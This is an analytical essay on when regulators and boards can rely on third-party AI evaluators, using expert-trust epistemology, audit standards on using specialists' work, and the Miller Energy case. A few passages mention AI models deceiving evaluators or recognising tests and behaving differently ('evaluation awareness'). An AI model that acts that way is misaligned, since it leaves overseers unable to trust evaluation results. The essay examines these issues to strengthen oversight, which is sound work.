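# When overseers can rely on third-party AI evaluators

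## What relying on an outside evaluator means

A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests a company's artificial intelligence (AI) models, or examines its safety practices, from outside the company. Overseers are the bodies that must decide whether a model is safe enough to release or keep in use, including regulators, boards of directors and the developers themselves. Relying on an evaluator means treating its findings as evidence for this decision without redoing the work behind them, as overseers usually do.

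A regulator acting as overseer decides whether a developer has met its legal duties and whether to intervene. In Illinois, for example, a law will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). A board of directors decides whether to let the executives' plans go ahead. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that serious or unresolved findings go to the board or a comparable body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The developer's own safety managers decide whether a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold and, if it has, whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough to proceed. The Frontier Model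 Forum, an association of AI developers, describes outside assessments as a possible input to both decisions.

These overseers differ in what they could check for themselves. Safety managers have direct access to the model, the logs and the engineers. Directors can ask for the same access but can rarely interpret what they find. Regulators often lack both the material and enough staff to interpret it.

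The best-known evaluators include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit; the UK AI Security Institute, a government body; and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models and has to account for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They mostly test models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 most evaluators of advanced models could only send inputs and read the outputs, as an ordinary customer can. An evaluator may also review a developer's risk report on its own models, as METR did with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage. Since March 2026 evaluators have also examined internal practices, in embedded assessments that give outsiders employee-like access to systems, staff and documents.

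A review of a risk report depends heavily on source data, which is information that the evaluator uses but did not produce. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four "AI Assurance Levels", based largely on how much the auditor takes on trust from the company. At the top level, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The two upper levels are not yet feasible, and Brundage and colleagues place the best practice of early 2026, including METR's review for Anthropic, at the lowest level. An overseer who relied on an evaluator at that level was therefore also relying in part on the developer.

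### Reliance, review and replication

An overseer can check an outside evaluator's finding without redoing the whole evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum describes several levels of checking for outsiders who examine a developer's tests, and an overseer could apply the same levels to the outsiders' own work.

In a review of the work, the overseer reads the methods and reasoning but does not run any tests. A good reviewer may notice that a test of biological knowledge measures general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon, or that the evaluator has treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. A review will not expose a bug in the test code, so someone has to run the tests again to find one. Partial replication repeats some of them, usually those with results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Full replication repeats the whole set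 with the same prompts and scoring. According to the Frontier Model Forum, replication often reveals mistakes in the original set-up, biased scoring, or results that change when a prompt is slightly reworded.

The same organisation lists the obstacles to replication: it takes staff time and computing power, it requires a nearly identical version of the model and complete records of the original procedure, and even then the answers vary because a model may not respond to the same prompt the same way twice. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine audit regimes in other industries and estimated, very roughly, that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI. Brundage and colleagues point out that governments struggle to recruit and keep such people.

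Secrecy on both sides adds to the difficulty. Developers guard the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, while evaluators guard their test questions, since a model trained on the questions would pass without having the property being tested. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a cryptographic method that lets an evaluation go ahead while each party keeps its secret, but the method does not by itself enable an overseer to repeat the result. Published documents do not by themselves enable this either. Anthropic released a technical report and a risk assessment with its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute evaluated the model independently. Yet *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) concludes that outsiders could not reproduce the claims that mattered for safety, partly because of redactions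 in the risk assessment.

Time is also short. Kalkar and colleagues note that developers have demanded extremely fast work from evaluators, and an overseer who waits for the evaluator's report before starting has even less time. There is also no settled procedure to repeat. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on protocols, the scope of external assessments or the disclosure of results.

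Even a government institute with relevant expertise may be unable to replicate a test it helped design. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 joint exercise in which Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and the published record does not show Kenya running any model. That record leaves open whether Kenya could have repeated the exercise, but it shows that taking part in an evaluation is different from controlling the computers and model access needed to repeat it.

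Overseers rely on outside evaluators because of cost, a shortage of specialists, and secrecy. The first two reasons don't cast doubt on the evaluators' findings. Secrecy is more of a concern, because the developer has a stake in the results and helps decide what stays secret, and therefore which findings anyone else can check.

### The novice and the expert

Philosophers have studied the overseer's position as a general problem of how someone without expertise can be justified in believing an expert. The modern discussion started with Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Hardwig argued that if A has evidence for a claim and B has none, B can still rationally believe the claim, provided that B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. B's reasons support only the belief that A has carried out the necessary inquiry, and add nothing to A's evidence for the claim.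 A chain of such appeals has to end with somebody who holds the evidence itself.

Both conditions matter in AI evaluation. A director may rely on a safety manager, who relies on an evaluator, who relies on logs that the developer selected, so the director ends up relying on the party under evaluation. And because evaluators depend on developers for access, an overseer has to ask whether the evaluator could make the inquiry at all, and whether its staff were good enough.

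Hardwig thought that deference was usually rational. A layman who insisted on checking everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than one who deferred. Scientists also depend on one another in this way. Hardwig's example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors. No single person could have performed the experiment, and its results would have been out of date before a lone researcher finished repeating it. On this account, researchers repeat one another's experiments only when the result is important and something about it looks wrong. AI developers describe a similar pattern of partial replication.

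Hardwig allowed a layman to refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is acting in bad faith or is covering for colleagues. Such objections count for more from a layman than from a fellow expert, because the fellow expert can test the argument and ignore the motive. An evaluator's objectivity, meaning its freedom from bias, conflicts of interest and outside influence, should therefore matter most to the overseers least able to check its work, usually boards and regulators.

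Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objected to Hardwig's description of this trust as blind. Goldman took the case of a novice who faces two experts in disagreement, and listed five kinds of evidence that the novice might use to choose between them:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the experts by third parties, including formal credentials
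- evidence of the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' past track records

A novice who cannot follow the technical steps of an argument between experts can still see how each expert handles objections. If one answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. Overseers of AI often lack this kind of evidence, since they may have a single outside report and no rival expert to challenge it. They also have few credentials to go by, because accreditation for AI evaluators is only beginning.

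Goldman considered track records perhaps the best of the five. A novice can use them because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only a specialist can judge today. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but everyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A finding that a model is safe can rarely be tested so clearly. If no harm follows, the evaluator may have been right, or the model may have been dangerous but nobody triggered the harm.

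An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Companies may have paid for studies of their more promising drugs, so the gap does not prove bias, but a reader who knew only who sponsored a study would still have had reason to discount a favourable result from a company-sponsored one. Auditing standards require auditors to look into a specialist's competence and objectivity before using the specialist's work.

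### What a clean report is worth

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous in some particular way, so the chance of danger before any evaluation is 20%. An evaluator detects the danger in 90% of the dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 5% of the safe ones. It therefore issues a clean report, one that finds no serious problem, on 20 dangerous models and 760 safe ones. An overseer who receives a clean report can then lower the estimated chance of danger from 20% to about 2.6% (20 of 780).

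Now suppose poor access cuts the detection rate to 50%. Or suppose the rate stays at 90%, but someone suppresses 30% of all adverse findings, both true and false, and the overseer receives clean reports instead.

| Invented case | Dangerous models with a clean report | Safe models with a clean report | Chance of danger after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, all findings reported | 20 of 200 | 760 of 800 | 2.6% |
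| 50% detection, all findings reported | 100 of 200 | 760 of 800 | 11.6% |
| 90% detection, 30% of adverse findings suppressed | 74 of 200 | 772 of 800 | 8.7% |

In general, the odds that a model is dangerous after a clean report equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a ratio: the chance of a clean report if the model is dangerous, divided by the chance of a clean report if it is safe. In these cases, the result depends almost entirely on the first chance, because the second hardly changes. Even if false alarms rose from 5% to 20%, the figure in the first row would only go from 2.6% to 3.0%.

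An evaluator's competence, scope and objectivity all affect how likely it is to report a danger that exists. An evaluator with the wrong expertise misses the danger, and one with too little access never sees it. One that lacks objectivity, or that needs the developer's permission to publish, may see the danger and still deliver a clean report. The overseer receives the same clean report in each case.

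Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) give some idea of the size of these effects in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One task was to detect a developer who answers a query with the model's response to some other input. Auditors that saw only the model's final prediction scored about 0.5 however much data or computing power they had, but those that could see the model's internal workings did better. Internal access added little when the task was to estimate whether a model treats two groups differently, because that can be measured from the outputs. An overseer therefore has to check whether the evaluator had the access needed to answer the particular question.

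Their work also shows that a method can fail on cases it was not built for. With full access and the most data, auditors trained to recognise one kind of lie by a language model averaged 0.99 on that kind and 0.67 on kinds that were new to them. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding about a product should likewise hold only for the version, uses and conditions that the evaluator examined. If the danger lies wholly outside those limits, a clean report is equally likely whether or not the danger exists, so the chance in the example stays at 20%.

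When some adverse reports are suppressed, an overseer can still trust the rest as much as before, though favorable reports lose much of their value. In the third row of the table, 154 adverse reports still reach the overseer and 126 of them (82%) are correct, the same share as without suppression. The possibility of suppression is worth taking seriously because, according to Kalkar and colleagues, developers largely decide what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public.

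A second evaluator can reduce the risk, but how much depends on whether it tends to miss the same dangers as the first. If another evaluator, equally good and fully independent, also issues a clean report, the chance of danger in the first case falls from 2.6% to about 0.3%. Goldman proved that a second expert's agreement adds nothing if that expert is just as likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right. In a less extreme case, suppose the second evaluator misses 80% of the dangers that the first one missed, and their false alarms remain independent. Two clean reports then leave the chance of danger at about 2.2%, compared with 2.6% after one. Evaluators can share blind spots without ever consulting each other if they test through the same restricted interface, use the same public benchmarks or work from the same source data.

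## The audit rules on using a specialist's work

Financial auditors have relied on outside experts for decades, and their profession has detailed rules for doing so. An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning errors large enough to matter to the people who use them. Some figures depend on knowledge accountants rarely have, such as how much oil a reservoir holds, what it will cost to clean up a polluted site, or how much a company will owe its pensioners. In these cases the auditor turns to a specialist, a person or firm with expertise in a field other than accounting or auditing.

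The rules depend heavily on whom the specialist works for. A company's specialist helps prepare its accounts, while an auditor's specialist helps check them. For example, an oil company might employ an engineer to estimate its reserves, and its auditor might hire a second engineer to examine the estimate.

Auditors in many countries follow International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 620, which covers the auditor's own specialists. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes it. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), publishes a British edition with a few local additions, *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 620* (2019). In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes separate standards for public company audits.

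### The steps in ISA 620

Under paragraph 3 of ISA 620, the auditor is solely responsible for the audit opinion, even when using a specialist. The auditor may still accept the specialist's conclusions as evidence after following the rest of the standard and finding the work adequate. When giving a clean opinion, the auditor must not mention the specialist unless the law requires it. If it does, the auditor must add that the mention does not reduce the auditor's responsibility. By contrast, Delaware law gives company directors some protection when they rely on experts.

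The amount of checking varies from case to case. Paragraph 8 directs the auditor to consider the subject of the specialist's work, how likely the accounts are to be wrong on that subject, and how much the audit depends on the work. The auditor must also consider any past experience with the specialist and whether the specialist is subject to the audit firm's quality controls. The work of an unfamiliar outsider who makes complex, subjective judgements about an important figure therefore needs more checking than that of a colleague who advises on a side issue.

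Paragraph 9 requires the auditor to evaluate the specialist's competence, capabilities and objectivity. Competence is the nature and level of the specialist's expertise, which has to match the question. An actuary who specialises in property insurance, for example, may know little about pensions. Capability is the ability to use that expertise in the circumstances, which can depend on time, resources or location. An excellent engineer given two days for a month's work lacks the capability. Objectivity again means freedom from bias and outside influence.

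Auditors can learn about all three from their own experience of the specialist, from other auditors, from publications, and from the specialist's licences or professional memberships. These sources overlap with the evidence Goldman thought a novice could use to choose between experts. The auditor may have to revise the assessment during the audit if conditions change or other evidence casts doubt on it.

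ISA 620 names five kinds of threat to objectivity but does not define them. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), which writes an ethics code for the profession, has since listed the interests and relationships that auditors should look for. The list, in IESBA's *Revisions to the Code Addressing Using the Work of an External Expert*, suggests an example of each threat:

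- **Self-interest:** the specialist owns shares in the company or earns a fee that depends on the result.
- **Self-review:** the specialist has to judge its own earlier work, such as advice it gave the company on the same matter.
- **Advocacy:** the specialist has spoken publicly in the company's favour.
- **Familiarity:** the specialist has a long association with the company, or a close relative among its directors.
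- **Intimidation:** the company puts pressure on the specialist, perhaps by threatening to sue.

When the specialist comes from outside the audit firm, the auditor has to ask the specialist about such interests and may ask the company too. For banks, listed companies and other "public interest entities", the British edition also requires the auditor to obtain the specialist's confirmation of independence. Safeguards can reduce many of these threats to an acceptable level, but they may not be enough if the specialist played a significant part in preparing the information under audit. A company's specialist therefore cannot normally also serve as the auditor's specialist on the same figures.

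Under paragraph 10, auditors need to understand the specialist's field well enough to set the scope of the work and judge whether the result is adequate, but they need not be able to do the work themselves. They can learn from experience with similar audits, from courses, or from discussions with the specialist and other auditors. They should find out which areas of the specialty matter to the audit, what professional standards apply, what data the specialist uses, and whether others in the field generally accept the methods.

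Under paragraph 11, the auditor and the specialist agree on the scope and objectives of the work, their respective responsibilities, how they will communicate, and confidentiality. The agreement should be in writing when appropriate, for instance when the work is complex or they have not worked together before. It can specify who will test the source data and what access the specialist will have to the company's files and staff. It can also record the specialist's consent for the auditor to disclose the findings, which matters most if the findings are unfavorable to the company.

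Once the specialist has finished, paragraph 12 requires the auditor to evaluate whether the work is adequate. The findings should be relevant, reasonable and consistent with the other evidence. The auditor also considers whether the report covers the right period and whether it contains any reservation or restriction on use that affects the audit. If the specialist used significant assumptions and methods, the auditor asks whether they are generally accepted in the field and suit the accounting rules, and why any of them differ from management's.

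The auditor must separately check that the source data is relevant, complete and accurate. The auditor can trace where the data came from, test the company's controls over it, and find out how it reached the specialist. If the data is too technical for the auditor to check, the specialist may test it, and the auditor then questions the specialist or reviews the tests.

To evaluate the work as a whole, the auditor can read the specialist's working papers, watch the work in progress, compare the results with published data or repeat some of the calculations. Repeating calculations partly replicates the work, but ISA 620 lists it as only one option. The other checks can reveal that an estimate conflicts with the rest of the evidence or starts from incomplete data. Even after all of them, the auditor could miss a subtle technical mistake unless they consult another specialist.

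If the specialist's work is inadequate, paragraph 13 gives the auditor two options: agree on further work with the specialist, or carry out additional audit procedures, which may include hiring another specialist. If neither resolves the problem, the auditor may have to issue a modified opinion to tell readers that the evidence was insufficient. The auditor can therefore decline to give a clean opinion without showing that the company's figure is wrong.

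### The American rules

Until 2020, American standards gave auditors the same duties towards a company's specialist as towards an outside specialist the auditor had hired. The PCAOB explained why it wanted to change this in *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2019), published by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator. The PCAOB said the old standard dated from the early 1970s, when specialists worked mainly on pensions, insurance reserves, and mineral and oil reserves. That standard required auditors to understand a specialist's methods and assumptions, but did not expressly require them to evaluate whether the methods were appropriate.

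Smaller audit firms typically asked the company's specialist about qualifications and relationships, sometimes with a questionnaire, but did not evaluate the specialist's methods. Larger firms generally did more than the standard required and often employed their own specialists to examine the company's estimates.

PCAOB inspectors found auditors who had not tested the company's data, had not understood the specialist's methods, or had not evaluated the specialist's qualifications. They found even more problems with the way auditors used their own specialists. Some auditors had not considered contradictory evidence that their specialist had identified. The notice also lists enforcement cases, including one over KPMG's audit of Miller Energy, an oil and gas company that had used a reserve report for the wrong purpose.

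One critic objected that the PCAOB had no clear evidence that its standards had caused these failures. The objection had some merit for auditors' own specialists. Inspectors had already seen fewer failures at some firms before the rules changed, possibly because those firms had begun to involve their specialists earlier and talk to them more often. Inspectors saw no similar improvement in the use of company specialists, so the case for stricter rules was stronger there.

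The PCAOB's new standards on using specialists apply to financial years ending on or after 15 December 2020. One of them, *AS 1210*, covers specialists whom the auditor hires from outside. Under paragraph .04, an auditor should not use the work of a specialist who lacks sufficient knowledge, skill and ability, however much extra checking the auditor does.

Under paragraph .11, if a specialist has a relationship with the company that affects its objectivity, the auditor should either hire another specialist or do more to evaluate the data, significant assumptions and methods. The less objective the specialist, the more evidence the auditor needs from this extra evaluation. If the specialist's objectivity is low, the auditor should check the work as if it came from the company's own specialist.

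Paragraph .12 lists circumstances that ordinarily call for more work, whoever the specialist is. They include a report with restrictions, disclaimers or limitations that affect how the auditor can use it, findings that conflict with other evidence, inappropriate methods, and data or assumptions without a reasonable basis. The auditor may therefore still be able to use a report that has a disclaimer, but cannot ignore the disclaimer.

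Company specialists come under Appendix A of the PCAOB's *AS 1105*. The auditor assesses the specialist's knowledge, skill and ability, and then whether the company can significantly affect the specialist's judgements, for instance through employment, ownership or a contract. The auditor also tests the accuracy and completeness of the company's data, and evaluates outside data, significant assumptions and methods. The amount of evidence that the auditor needs from all this depends on four factors:

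- how significant the specialist's work is to the auditor's conclusion
- how great the risk is that the figure in question contains a material misstatement
- how much knowledge, skill and ability the specialist has
- how far the company can affect the specialist's judgements, conclusions or findings

The first two factors determine how much evidence the auditor needs, and the other two affect how reliable the specialist's work is as evidence. *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025), which gives the views of PCAOB staff, illustrates these factors with invented cases. In one, an experienced petroleum engineer works for an oil company and reports to its chief financial officer, and much of the engineer's pay depends on the company's earnings. The risk of misstatement is high and the audit depends heavily on the engineer's estimate. Although the engineer is skilled,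 the auditor needs more persuasive evidence because management could influence the estimate.

In another case, an actuary from a highly regarded firm calculates a manufacturer's pension obligations. The risk and the importance of the work are again high. But the actuary has no other relationship with the manufacturer, and the actuarial firm has many other clients, so the auditor can do less checking than if the manufacturer had more influence or the actuary less skill. The auditor does not have to be equally suspicious of both specialists, even though each was hired by the company being audited.

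The auditor evaluates whether a specialist's work provides enough appropriate evidence for the figure in the accounts. Even for a company specialist, the PCAOB staff write that this evaluation "does not require reperforming the work of the company specialist". The auditor also doesn't have to establish that the work meets every technical requirement of the specialist's field. If the auditor doubts the specialist's skill or freedom from the company's influence, one option is to stop using the work.

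The staff also describe common failures, without saying how often each occurs. Some auditors put a company specialist's report in the audit file without evaluating it. Others overlooked information that contradicted the report, failed to test an estimate they had identified as risky, or did not bring in a specialist when they lacked the knowledge to check an area themselves.

Some auditors examined the financial data that the company had given its specialist and learned about the main assumptions and methods, but failed to test the other data, such as the geological and engineering data behind estimates of reserves and the employee records behind pension calculations. If the company supplied incomplete records, an estimate can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct.

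### The 2026 prohibition

The international rules are becoming more explicit about when an auditor must reject a specialist's work. The IAASB (2026) has added paragraph 9A to ISA 620, which forbids auditors to use a specialist's work if they conclude that the specialist lacks the necessary competence or capabilities, or that threats to the specialist's objectivity cannot be eliminated or reduced to an acceptable level. The paragraph applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so for a company whose financial year starts in January, it will first affect the 2027 accounts.

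The ban was previously implicit in the standard. The IAASB (2026) reports that it first intended only to add guidance. It received 50 responses to its draft, and several respondents, including an international forum of audit regulators, wanted more explicit requirements. One argument was that an explicit ban would make practice more consistent, including in countries that do not adopt IESBA's ethics code.

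The code contains a similar ban, which takes effect on the same date. It goes further by forbidding accountants to use an outside specialist's work when they cannot determine whether the specialist is competent, capable or objective. This can happen even if nobody has done anything wrong, for example if a confidentiality law prevents the specialist from disclosing its interests.

The staff paper accompanying IESBA's *Revisions to the Code Addressing Using the Work of an External Expert* (2025) gives the reasons for the ban. IESBA accepted that safeguards could deal with some threats to objectivity. For instance, a specialist can sell shares in the company or hand the affected part of the work to somebody else. But it concluded that no safeguard could make up for missing competence or capability, which is also the American position on skill.

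Some respondents asked IESBA to let auditors use the work of a specialist who lacked competence, capability or objectivity if the auditors performed additional procedures, and they cited AS 1210 as a precedent. IESBA considered whether auditors could treat the work like information from the company, which they must test before using. The IAASB objected strongly that additional procedures could not compensate for a fundamental lack of any of the three qualities. IESBA agreed and added that using such work would compromise the accountant's integrity.

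The two systems therefore agree about unskilled specialists and differ mainly about those with serious conflicts of interest:

| What the auditor concludes about an outside specialist it has hired | International rules from December 2026 | AS 1210 |
|---|---|---|
| The specialist lacks the necessary skill | Do not use the work | Do not use the work |
| Safeguards can reduce a threat to objectivity to an acceptable level | Apply them and use the work if it is adequate | Do extra checks in proportion to the lost objectivity, or hire another specialist |
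| Safeguards cannot reduce the threat enough | Do not use the work | Check it like a company specialist's work, or hire another specialist |
| The auditor cannot tell whether the specialist is competent or objective | IESBA's code forbids use of the work | No express rule |

The American scale lets auditors use evidence that may be good. A skilled engineer with a financial tie to the company may have made a sound estimate, and an auditor who tests the data and assumptions has a fair chance of finding out whether it is sound. But an auditor who is short of time may do too little of this testing and use the report anyway. A ban is easier to enforce, but it also excludes some sound work.

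In practice the gap is narrower than it looks in the table. One safeguard IESBA lists is having another qualified professional evaluate the specialist's work, which closely resembles an extra check under the American rules. The code's ban also does not cover company specialists. Their work counts as information from management, so an auditor may still use it after testing it.

The main practical objection to the ban was that specialists are scarce. Respondents asked the IAASB to make clear that auditors could use safeguards, which they considered particularly important for smaller audit firms and in countries with few experts. The IAASB replied that the existing guidance already allowed safeguards and that paragraph 9A made this more prominent. The ban applies only to threats that remain unacceptable after the auditor tries to deal with them.

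IESBA faced a related complaint that its disclosure requirements would make it harder for smaller firms to find specialists. It responded with a shorter list of disclosures for most engagements, in which the specialist has to report financial interests, conflicts of interest, and past or present work for the company. The list for audits of public interest entities has 15 items.

These replies deal with only part of the objection, because safeguards help with specialists' conflicts of interest but not with a shortage of competent specialists. IESBA considered a temporary exemption for emerging fields and rejected it as contrary to the public interest. Instead, its code recognises that a new field may have no professional bodies or standards, and suggests that the accountant consider the specialist's experience in a similar or established field.

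### Where an AI evaluator fits

These rules do not bind a regulator or board that reads an evaluation of an AI model, but the roles are similar enough for the rules to be useful. The overseer corresponds to the auditor, the developer to the company, and the developer's claim that a model is safe enough to the accounts. The evaluator's role depends on who chose it and for what purpose.

| Arrangement | Closest audit role | What the overseer should do |
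|---|---|---|
| A regulator's own staff test the model | Specialist employed by the auditor | Supervise and review the work |
| A regulator or board hires an outside evaluator | Specialist hired by the auditor | Assess competence and objectivity, agree the scope, review the work |
| A developer hires an evaluator and gives the report to a regulator | Company specialist | Also test the developer's data, and evaluate the assumptions and methods |

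The same report can therefore have a different standing for different readers. If a developer's safety managers hire an evaluator to challenge their own risk assessment, they can reasonably regard the evaluator as their own specialist. To a regulator, the evaluator is closer to a company specialist, because the developer chose it and is using its findings to support a claim. A board is somewhere in between, because it oversees the managers who commissioned the work. It has reason to ask who selected the evaluator and whether the evaluator can report directly to the board.

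Government institutes are hard to place in the table. The UK AI Security Institute does not work for the developers whose models it tests, and a British ministry could treat it much like an in-house specialist. But a developer may decide which version of a model an institute receives and for how long, which would let it affect the findings without influencing the institute's staff.

Suppose a regulator receives a clean report on a model that might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks, and the developer chose and paid the evaluator. The regulator could use the four factors in AS 1105 to decide how thoroughly to check the report. If the report is the main evidence that the model is safe, and a mistake could cause great harm, the first two factors both call for strong evidence. The regulator would need to check less if the evaluator's team had long experience of testing computer security,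 and more if the contract let the developer limit the tests or block publication.

The regulator could confirm, without repeating the evaluation, that the evaluator tested the version the developer plans to release, with the same tools and safeguards. It could also ask how the developer selected any logs it supplied, and compare a sample with the original records. These checks correspond to testing the geological data behind an estimate of oil reserves. A regulator that reviewed only the evaluator's scoring would make the same mistake as the auditors who checked only the financial data.

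The analogy is weaker on competence. Under the American standards, auditors should consider a specialist's licence or accreditation, experience and reputation. An actuary or petroleum engineer may have decades of experience and belong to a professional body that can discipline them. AI evaluation has no general licence, little accreditation and a short track record.

IESBA's suggestion about neighbouring fields helps with some evaluations. An overseer can judge a cyberattack evaluation partly by the team's record in ordinary security testing, and a biological one by its laboratory experience. It is harder to name an established field that would qualify someone to detect deception by a language model.

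Auditors ask whether a specialist's methods are generally accepted in the field and suit the accounting rules. Overseers of AI often have no such standard to check against, because there is little consensus on evaluation protocols. Two competent evaluators could use different tests and reach different conclusions without either breaking a recognised rule. The overseer then has to judge whether the method suits the particular question, which takes more technical knowledge than checking that it is customary.

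Unlike oil reserves, AI models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. This is called evaluation awareness, and auditors face a similar problem when they watch a company's employees carry out a procedure. AS 1105 warns that people may behave differently under observation, and that the evidence covers only the time when the auditor was watching. An auditor can look for records from days when nobody was observing the staff. An overseer could similarly ask for evidence from a model's ordinary use, though there may be little of it for an unreleased model.

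The audit rules also assume a fairly knowledgeable reader, since an auditor has professional training and must understand the specialist's field well enough to judge the work. Many directors and some regulators could not meet that requirement for AI. IESBA treats an accountant's inability to understand and explain a specialist's conclusions as a threat in its own right, along with a lack of time to evaluate the work and pressure to defer to the specialist's authority. An overseer that doesn't understand AI well enough to judge the work may need its own technical adviser before it can make much use of an evaluator's report.

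IESBA bars accountants from using specialists whose competence or objectivity they cannot determine. Applied literally to AI, this rule could exclude many evaluations and leave the overseer with the developer's own claims, which are usually weaker evidence. The American approach to objectivity seems more practical while most evaluators still depend on developers for access. It lets an overseer use a report from an evaluator that isn't fully independent and check it more closely. This works only if the overseer has the staff and access to do the checking. Otherwise, the overseer should give the report less weight.

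## Miller Energy: a reserve report used for the wrong purpose

Miller Energy Resources, whose audit the PCAOB cited when it rewrote its rules, was a small Tennessee oil company until it bought oil and gas properties in Alaska in December 2009. According to the SEC's *Order Making Findings and Imposing a Cease-and-Desist Order and Penalties* (2016), Miller Energy paid $2.25 million in cash and took on liabilities it valued at about $2 million. Three months later it reported the properties at $480 million, more than 100 times what they had cost. Almost all of this was $368 million for oil and gas and $110 million for "fixed assets" such as pipelines and processing facilities. Miller Energy's share price rose from $0.61 to $6.60 in less than four months.

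Accounting rules required Miller Energy to record the properties at fair value, the price they would fetch in an orderly sale on the date of the purchase. A company that buys property cheaply in a forced sale therefore records more than it paid and reports the difference as a gain, so a value far above the price did not prove that the accounts were wrong. The auditor had to find out whether Miller Energy had really bought the properties at a bargain. The company offered two supporting documents, one from a firm of petroleum engineers and the other apparently from an insurance broker.

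### The engineers' report

A reserve report estimates how much oil and gas a company can expect to recover from its properties. The engineers sort the reserves into proved, probable and possible, according to the chance of recovering them. They can also forecast the income and costs from production and discount the result by 10% a year, before tax, to get a figure called PV-10. Oil companies publish such figures so that investors can compare reserves by a standard method. A buyer would instead choose a discount rate to suit the risks of the field.

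The engineers Miller Energy hired in January 2010 believed their report was for disclosure to investors. Their two-page engagement letter did not mention fair value, and on page 3 of the report they wrote that the values "should not be construed as our estimate of fair market value". The SEC found that the chief financial officer, Paul Boyd, nevertheless entered the full $368 million as fair value, without questioning the engineers' assumptions or contacting them. In its next annual report, Miller Energy told investors that its PV-10 figures did not represent fair value.

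A valuer could have used the report as a starting point. The SEC's *Division of Enforcement's Initial Pre-Hearing Brief* (2016), which sets out the enforcement staff's allegations, includes a preliminary estimate by their valuation expert, David Lerman, of the adjustments a buyer would have made:

| Step | Effect on the value of the oil and gas ($ million) |
|---|---|
| PV-10 figure in the reserve report | 368 |
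| Allow for rising oil and gas prices | +228 |
| Deduct income tax | −90 |
| Use a discount rate that reflects the risks | −179 |
| Allow for the uncertainty of probable and possible reserves | −180 |
| Correct the understated costs | −66 |
| Include the cost of plugging and abandoning the wells | −41 |
| Estimated fair value | 40 |

Miller Energy argued that the report's cautious price forecasts made up for the missing allowance for risk. By Lerman's figures they did, but not by enough to also offset the adjustments for tax and the discount rate. A PV-10 figure leaves out tax and uses a 10% discount rate by definition, so those adjustments do not imply that the engineers made a mistake. Lerman's $40 million was still about nine times the purchase price, so even on the staff's case Miller Energy had found a bargain, though a far smaller one than it reported.

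The engineers also relied on cost forecasts from Miller Energy, and the SEC found that David Hall, who ran the Alaskan business, had knowingly understated them. Hall's internal documents put the cost of a new well in the largest field, Redoubt Shoal, at about $13 million, but he told the engineers to use $4.6 million. The previous owner had spent $32.50 on operations for each barrel of oil or its equivalent in 2008 and $55.42 in the first half of 2009, while the forecasts in the reserve report implied $4.

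Lerman's table attributes only $66 million of the overstatement to these costs. This may understate their importance, because a cost lowers the valuation by less once the valuer has applied a higher discount rate and marked down the uncertain reserves. The SEC found that low cost forecasts were the main reason Redoubt Shoal appeared to have any value, and that field accounted for $291 million of the $368 million.

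Hall had first approached another engineering firm, which had prepared reserve reports for the two previous owners and knew the operating history. That firm refused to assign any value to Redoubt Shoal, saying it did not want to be associated with a report suggesting value that probably wasn't there. According to the SEC, Miller Energy chose the new firm because of this refusal, and Boyd knew it. Even if the new engineers were as skilled and honest as the old ones, they could still have produced an inflated figure from the costs they received.

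### The broker's report

In February 2010 Boyd needed a value for the fixed assets. Miller Energy asked an insurance broker for a report on fair value or replacement cost, but the broker said it could not provide replacement costs. A consulting firm offered to estimate them in two to three weeks for $15,000 to $18,000. One person on a call with Boyd recalled being told that this was too slow and that "some third party" had to sign off on the number.

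The SEC found that Boyd and Hall then decided to use an old study by the broker. The study was originally titled "Loss Estimates Study" and was meant to estimate possible losses from events such as fires. Hall gave a subordinate edits that changed the title to "Asset replacement cost study", and the version that went to the auditor left out the broker's method and analysis. The remaining numbers had all come from Miller Energy and the previous owners. Two employees of the broker who knew the study well confirmed that nobody at the broker had ever checked those numbers.

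The $110 million would have been wrong even if the broker had carefully estimated every replacement cost. The reserve report already valued the income from the oil and gas, and the company needed the platform, pipelines and processing facilities to earn it. Miller Energy had counted the same assets twice. The SEC staff compared the facilities to a bus, which has no value beyond the income from its route.

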